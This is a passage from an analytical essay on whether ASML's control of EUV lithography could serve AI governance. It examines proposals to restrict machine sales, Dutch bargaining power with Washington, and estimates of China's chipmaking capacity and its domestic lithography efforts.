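In 2022 the American commentator Matthew Yglesias presented ASML as a possible way to regulate AI in general, rather than only Chinese AI (Yglesias (2022), in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*). A more specific, informal suggestion from within the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, is that the EU let ASML service a fab only if the fab restricted its chips to AI companies that followed safety rules. The suggestion includes neither a draft law nor an account of who would judge compliance.

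In 2026, Otto Barten, a co-author of *How to Catch a GPU*, and Kritika Maheshwari argued in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* for restricting who may buy ASML's most advanced machines, according to van Gerven (2026) in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*. Buyers would have to uphold the rule of law and pursue AI peacefully, safely and sustainably, under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Van Gerven, an editor at the Dutch trade magazine *Bits&Chips*, shared their concerns but argued that only international agreements could set meaningful limits on AI.

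Terafab is an unusually simple case, because the same person would control the fab and an AI developer. TSMC makes chips for many designers, whose customers sell or rent the chips to others. To enforce a safety condition, ASML would have to rely on TSMC, TSMC on Nvidia, and Nvidia on everyone who bought its processors. Someone would still have to monitor the data centres, as other compute governance proposals require. ASML could add a penalty by withdrawing lithography service from fabs that ignored the rules, but this would be drastic, because those fabs would also stop making chips for phones, cars and hospitals.

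### The machines already in place

A complete halt to EUV sales would not stop the production of AI chips. If all of the 250 to 300 EUV machines that Patel counted worked on AI chips, at three and a half machines per gigawatt, the possible output would be:

250 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 71 gigawatts a year

300 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 86 gigawatts a year

Either figure exceeds Altman's gigawatt a week, and faster machines would raise both. In practice, many of the machines make chips for phones and personal computers, but fabs could switch more of them to AI if prices rose. The halt would leave present output unchanged, but stopping at 300 machines instead of the 700 that Patel expected by the end of the decade would cut potential output by more than half.

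Withdrawing service would also affect machines already installed. Fortune (2024) reported that the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment in China. Nobody knows how fast an EUV fleet would decline without ASML's engineers, but Khan thought that imported chipmaking equipment in general could take years to fall into disrepair.

Full control over lithography machines would determine only the number and quality of chips. The same processor can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and nothing in the lithography process shows which it will train. Sastry and colleagues note that even the chip receives only very low-level instructions, from which it is hard to tell what a program is for. Rules about particular kinds of AI therefore need checks in the data centre or on the finished model.

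Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, for three reasons. Smugglers move them through third countries. Developers get more from each chip through better algorithms and model design, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done. And countries gain from AI by spreading it through their economies, which often takes only small models. Chatham House recommends several layers of control, which together would be harder to evade than any one alone: limits on the compute used for training, restrictions on who can run queries on a model and at what scale, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud.

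Smuggling is a much weaker objection to controls on lithography, because the machines are large and fragile. Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they reduce the value of any limit on hardware. But the proposed layers also depend on hardware. A limit on training compute works only if governments can find large clusters, and cloud checks work only if developers cannot easily get their own chips. Chatham House itself accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources and will remain a key tool.

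### Dutch bargaining power

Hosting ASML does not necessarily let the Dutch government use the company's monopoly as it likes. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, by Dylan, who signs with a first name only and previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, tests this through interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials about the 2022–2024 negotiations over immersion DUV exports to China. ASML was chosen as a favourable case because, if it gave the Dutch government little influence over Washington, weaker chokepoints would probably give other countries even less.

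The interviews supported the view that without American pressure, the Dutch would not have imposed their controls when they did. Dylan also asked why the United States had not used the foreign direct product rule to impose its own controls. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". Officials mentioned the value of alliances and the risk that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products, but no former American official cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

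Some evidence suggests the opposite. American officials described their October 2022 controls, which hurt American equipment makers, as partly a concession to win Dutch support. The Dutch government then took months to introduce its own controls, and ASML kept shipping under licence until January 2024. China's share of ASML's immersion DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023. Even the American rule of October 2023, which claimed authority over some Dutch machines, was useful to the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that Washington had forced it to act.

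Dylan finds these signs of leverage unconvincing. The United States would not have adopted the 2022 controls unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chip production. The US and Dutch governments had also agreed the timetable in advance. When US officials learned how many machines ASML was shipping, the Dutch government revoked some of the licences.

Dylan draws three conditions from this case for a middle power, a country with some influence but much less than the United States or China. It must control something that the leading power cannot easily replace. A cutoff must hurt the leading power more than the middle power. And the middle power must be able to withstand escalation, including in other areas such as finance or security, long enough for the cutoff to have an effect. The Netherlands has the irreplaceable product, but ASML depends on American light sources, software and licensed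 patents. Cutting off EUV deliveries would hurt the United States badly and might ruin ASML.

The officials' lack of fear of retaliation is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the Dutch were not threatening to withhold machines from American chipmakers and officials had little reason to plan for it. The officials also cared about the alliance, which gave the Dutch some influence because Washington wanted their voluntary cooperation. The post previews a longer paper and does not give the number of interviews, so it is hard to judge how widely its findings apply.

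Others see more potential in the Dutch position. Ghori, in *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*, argues that even a hint that the Dutch might break with their allies on China could change world politics. Van der Lugt (2024), in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, regards American pressure on the company as a European problem rather than a Dutch one. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk argue that Washington's need for Dutch cooperation gives Europe leverage. But export control is a national power under EU law, as Tech Policy Press points out. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that member states still write and enforce their own controls. The EU could not order ASML to supply only safe AI developers unless its members gave it new powers or the Dutch agreed to act on its behalf.

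The purpose of a restriction affects how much bargaining power the Dutch government would need. It has American support when it denies machines to China. If it made supplying TSMC or Intel conditional on how American companies develop AI, it would probably face American opposition, and Washington could retaliate by restricting the parts ASML needs to build its machines.

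## Has withholding EUV limited China's AI compute, and can it last?

Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese fab has an EUV machine, and by one estimate from early 2026, China has 1–2 percent as much advanced chip capacity as the United States and its partners. But China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI chips on immersion DUV machines, and Chinese companies are trying to build their own DUV and EUV machines. Most forecasts put a usable Chinese EUV machine in 2030 or later.

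### The alleged machine in China

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML executives that an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied this and said it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China, according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*.

US officials offered no public evidence that an advanced ASML machine had reached China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated requests for proof. Unnamed senior officials said they had signs that ASML was acting in bad faith, including exports of EUV-related equipment, but would not share them because the information was sensitive. The United States had raised similar suspicions before,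 also without evidence.

ASML's denial covers only machines the company shipped, so it does not rule out one that another owner resold. ASML argues against that possibility by pointing out that an EUV machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing. Designs are easier to move than machines, and in 2018 a US court found that a competitor founded by former ASML staff had stolen ASML's secrets.

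One smuggled EUV machine would add little to China's output. At the speed Dylan Patel assumed, it could do the EUV work for about 30,000 3 nm wafers a year, roughly half the number needed for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Even that would require a fab that had mastered the rest of the 3 nm process. The machine would probably be more useful to engineers trying to copy it than to a fab.

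Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said in September that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). His remark is only weak evidence that China has no smuggled EUV machine, because he would have had good reason not to mention one.

### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

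SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022, write Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres in AEI's *The Lithography Loophole*. It made them by multi-patterning on immersion DUV machines, whose limit in one exposure is about 43 nm. Besides splitting a pattern between masks, a fab can print a line, coat its two sides with a thin film and remove the original, which leaves two thinner lines where there was one. Repeating the process gives four:

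43 ÷ 2 ≈ 21 nm

43 ÷ 4 ≈ 11 nm

The second figure is slightly below the 12 nm that ASML's standard EUV machine can print in one exposure, so resolution alone does not prevent SMIC from making 5 nm chips. But this method produces only regular, parallel lines. The fab needs more masks to cut them into circuits, and every additional step costs money and can introduce defects.

A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. About a dozen layers are so fine that an immersion machine must expose each one two to four times. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs therefore use 1.5 to 2 times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

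They put the cost of SMIC's 5 nm process at 40–50 percent above TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. Both figures come from a March 2025 article on the hardware site TechPowerUp, which appeared before SMIC had finished developing the process. If the extra cost is per wafer, and if TSMC's yield is 80 percent (an assumption made here for comparison), the cost of each working chip relative to TSMC's would be:

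1.45 × 80 ÷ 20 = 5.8

Few commercial customers would pay nearly six times as much for a chip if they could buy from TSMC, but Huawei cannot, and the Chinese state has strong reasons to help cover the cost.

Huawei is also trying to get more from the process nodes it has. Its "logic folding" design, used in the most expensive Mate 90 phones, arranges circuits in more than one plane to shorten the wires between them. Huawei forecasts that the approach will match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, according to *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If folding means stacking layers of transistors, a fab still has to print every layer, so the chip would take up less area but need no less lithography.

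### How many chips could the machines print?

Fedasiuk and Torres estimated what China could make with the immersion machines it bought in a single year. ASML shipped 129 of them worldwide in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of sales:

129 × 0.7 ≈ 90 machines

Most were models that can expose 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At the lower speed, running without a break, one machine could make:

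275 × 24 × 365 ≈ 2.4 million passes a year

Ninety machines could therefore make about 216 million passes, which Fedasiuk and Torres say could support several million 7 nm wafers a year. They do not give the number of passes per wafer. At 80 passes each, the machines could process 2.7 million wafers. If the repeated exposures come on top of the 80 steps, a wafer could need up to 116 passes, which would reduce the total to 1.9 million. The total could also be higher, because fabs can print the coarser layers on older machines that don't use immersion.

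No fab runs its machines at full speed all year. If these machines ran 90 percent of the time, as Patel assumed for EUV, and at half their rated speed, they could make about 97 million passes. At 116 passes per wafer, that is enough for 840,000 wafers.

Yield reduces the number of usable chips further. About 60 chips of the largest size a lithography machine can print fit on a wafer. At the 20 percent yield reported for 5 nm, which is probably too pessimistic for 7 nm, 12 of them would work:

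840,000 × 12 ≈ 10 million working chips a year

Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do an AI processor's calculations. Even under these harsh assumptions, the machines bought in 2024 could print about six times that many. Those machines are only part of China's fleet of several hundred.

Some of those machines must be making other products, such as memory and chips for cars and appliances. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the number of lithography machines was not Huawei's main limit. Making an AI processor also requires high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips placed next to the logic die) and a packaging plant to join the parts. Without enough of either, extra logic dies would sit in storage. Fedasiuk and Torres count both memory and packaging as bottlenecks, although they consider logic chips the hardest part to replicate. SemiAnalysis,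 Patel's firm, called memory the bottleneck in the title of a September 2025 study of Huawei's production.

Fedasiuk and Torres use their estimate to argue that Congress should restrict machines according to what they can print, presume denial of export licenses for advanced lithography to all of China, and stop ASML from servicing capable machines already there. If their estimate is roughly right, ending new sales would do little to reduce Huawei's output in the near term, because China already has more machines than Huawei needs. A servicing ban could reduce it more. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an industry expert who says the machines need ASML's maintenance about every six months. CNAS expects the fleet to degrade significantly within a year without it.

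### What China has made so far

Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend AI processors in 2025. But most contained dies that TSMC had made and Huawei had stockpiled before US sanctions took effect, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, so the total is weak evidence of SMIC's own output. The 1.6 million dies for 2026 are a target, and because some Ascend processors contain two dies, they could be enough for only 800,000 processors. SMIC would have to make a growing share of the dies as the stockpile ran out, which makes 2026 a better test of Chinese production than 2025.

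Fedasiuk and Torres cite a February 2026 article in *Time* for the estimate that China has 1–2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. They conclude that Chinese AI companies lack the compute to serve their models to users around the world. The lack of EUV helps explain why SMIC's most advanced chips are expensive and its yields low, but it cannot explain the whole gap with the US-led industry, because the United States also restricts other chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory.

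China could partly compensate for weaker chips by using more of them. CNAS argues that the extra electricity needed would be less of a problem for China than for other countries, because it is adding new energy sources ten times as fast as the United States. But large numbers of weaker chips lose time passing data to one another, as Patel pointed out, so doubling the number of chips does not double the useful compute.

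### China's own EUV machine

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers had worked on it. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The official target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

Producing EUV light is an early step toward a production machine. Nikon built a complete EUV test machine but never sold an EUV machine for production, and ASML took years to get from its first EUV machines to high-volume manufacturing. CNAS warns that Beijing has overstated its progress on chip equipment before.

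Another Chinese effort became public in October 2026, when Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024, showed a prototype light source. The company gives its output as just over 15 watts and says that 90 percent of its components are Chinese. Staff at the exhibition expected mass production in three to five years, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), which notes that the performance figures are the company's own. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018, as HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) points out:

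250 ÷ 15 ≈ 17

With a seventeenth of the light, a machine would need about seventeen times as long to expose each part of a wafer. Langdao's source uses a 1,000-watt laser, so at the same efficiency it would need a laser of nearly 17,000 watts to match ASML's 2018 output. It would also have to withstand the additional heat and tin debris. Langdao is developing a more powerful source.

ASML's light sources will be more powerful by then. The company plans sources of more than 1,000 watts, according to van Gerven's *XLight secures $40M to develop EUV light source* (2025). It expects its machines to process about 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade, compared with 220 for its current standard model, according to TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output* (2026).

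A light source is also only one part of the machine, as Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* stresses. China would still need mirrors like those from Zeiss, stages accurate to less than a nanometre, and a way to make all the parts work together for months. In *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, analysts at the research firm TechInsights described an earlier Chinese source, which used an electrical discharge, as 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power.

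South Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspected that the publicity had other purposes. Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University, thought China might be trying to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, of Seoul National University, said state-backed projects were under pressure to show results and prototypes helped attract money.

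| Forecast made | Source | What it covers | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | CSET | Commercial Chinese EUV machine | 2031 at the earliest, perhaps never |
| December 2025 | Official target, reported by Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| December 2025 | People close to the project, reported by Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| October 2026 | Langdao staff, reported by EconoTimes | Mass production of a light source | 2029–2031 |
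| October 2026 | Experts interviewed by Jo | Viable Chinese EUV machine | Doubtful before 2036 |

These dates conflict less than they seem to, because a laboratory could print a working chip in 2030 and still be years away from building a machine reliable enough for daily use in a fab.

China could benefit from its own EUV machines even if they were worse than ASML's. If a Chinese machine worked at a tenth of the speed Patel assumed, a gigawatt of AI chips would take about 34 machines instead of 3.4. That would be a very poor investment for TSMC, but a government might accept it if no other supply existed. However, China has not shown that it can produce the hundreds of precision mirrors those machines would need.

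### Chinese immersion machines with German lenses

China is closer to having its own immersion DUV machine. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company, helped develop the first advanced one made in China, and both SMIC and Huawei were testing it by September 2026, according to a *Financial Times* investigation described in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fedasiuk and Torres write that the machine was designed for 28 nm chips, but that SMIC was trying to make 7 nm and possibly 5 nm chips with it through multi-patterning.

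Huawei is coordinating the work. It invests in lithography suppliers and helps get their machines into fabs, including SMIC's. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told the *Financial Times* that Huawei had taken on "a project management role". New machines need this support because a fab risks ruining wafers while engineers find the machines' faults. Yuliangsheng was spun out of SiCarrier, an equipment maker that the newspaper has linked closely to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation with it.

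Yuliangsheng's machine reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both claims are true, the lenses reached Yuliangsheng indirectly, perhaps from used machines. A few such lenses could support a prototype or a small production run, but China would need its own lens maker to replace ASML's machines in large numbers. Until it has one, control over Zeiss lenses could limit China's output of DUV machines even after it learns to assemble them.

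### Do controls slow China down or speed it up?

ASML argues that cutting China off completely would help its Chinese competitors. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, gave a fuller argument in an interview with Semafor, which the Chinese outlet 观察者网 described in *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026). Fouquet accepted controls on very advanced technology but warned that a country with no hope of buying foreign machines would double or triple its own efforts. He argued that selling older machines keeps China behind and dependent, and said ASML had held close to 100 percent of the Chinese market for almost 30 years.

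ASML has an interest in this argument because it sells to China. The market share gives the argument some support, since Chinese fabs kept buying ASML's DUV machines after they lost access to EUV. But they had few domestic alternatives, so the share may reflect only how hard lithography is.

CNAS argues the opposite. China has been trying to build its own chip industry for more than a decade, so new restrictions would not change that goal, but they would deprive it of foreign machines that help China reach it. China also has few high-end lithography engineers. Without ASML's servicing, some of them would have to repair old machines instead of developing new ones.

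A ban could both lead China to spend more on its own machines and make progress harder. Ahn's doubts about Chinese EUV suggest that extra money can only help so much, since engineers still have to solve problems that took ASML decades. The case that a ban would speed up China's progress is stronger for immersion DUV, because a Chinese machine already exists and a ban would guarantee it customers.

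SMIC's purchases could help show which effect is larger. ASML can still export its least accurate immersion machines from the Netherlands without a licence. If Chinese fabs replace those with domestic models as quickly as they replace the restricted ones, the cause is more likely to be China's long-standing industrial policy than the controls. If they switch only where ASML cannot sell, the controls are probably creating the market for domestic machines. The comparison would be imperfect, because early Chinese machines will compete with the less accurate models first, and officials may press fabs to buy them.

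Funding and hiring records would help too, if they showed whether Chinese lithography work grew faster after the restrictions of 2019, 2022 and 2023 than before, but much of that information is secret. A servicing ban would be a quicker test. If CNAS is right, output from China's ASML machines should fall noticeably within a year. If Chinese engineers kept the machines running and Yuliangsheng's orders rose, Fouquet's warning would seem more credible.
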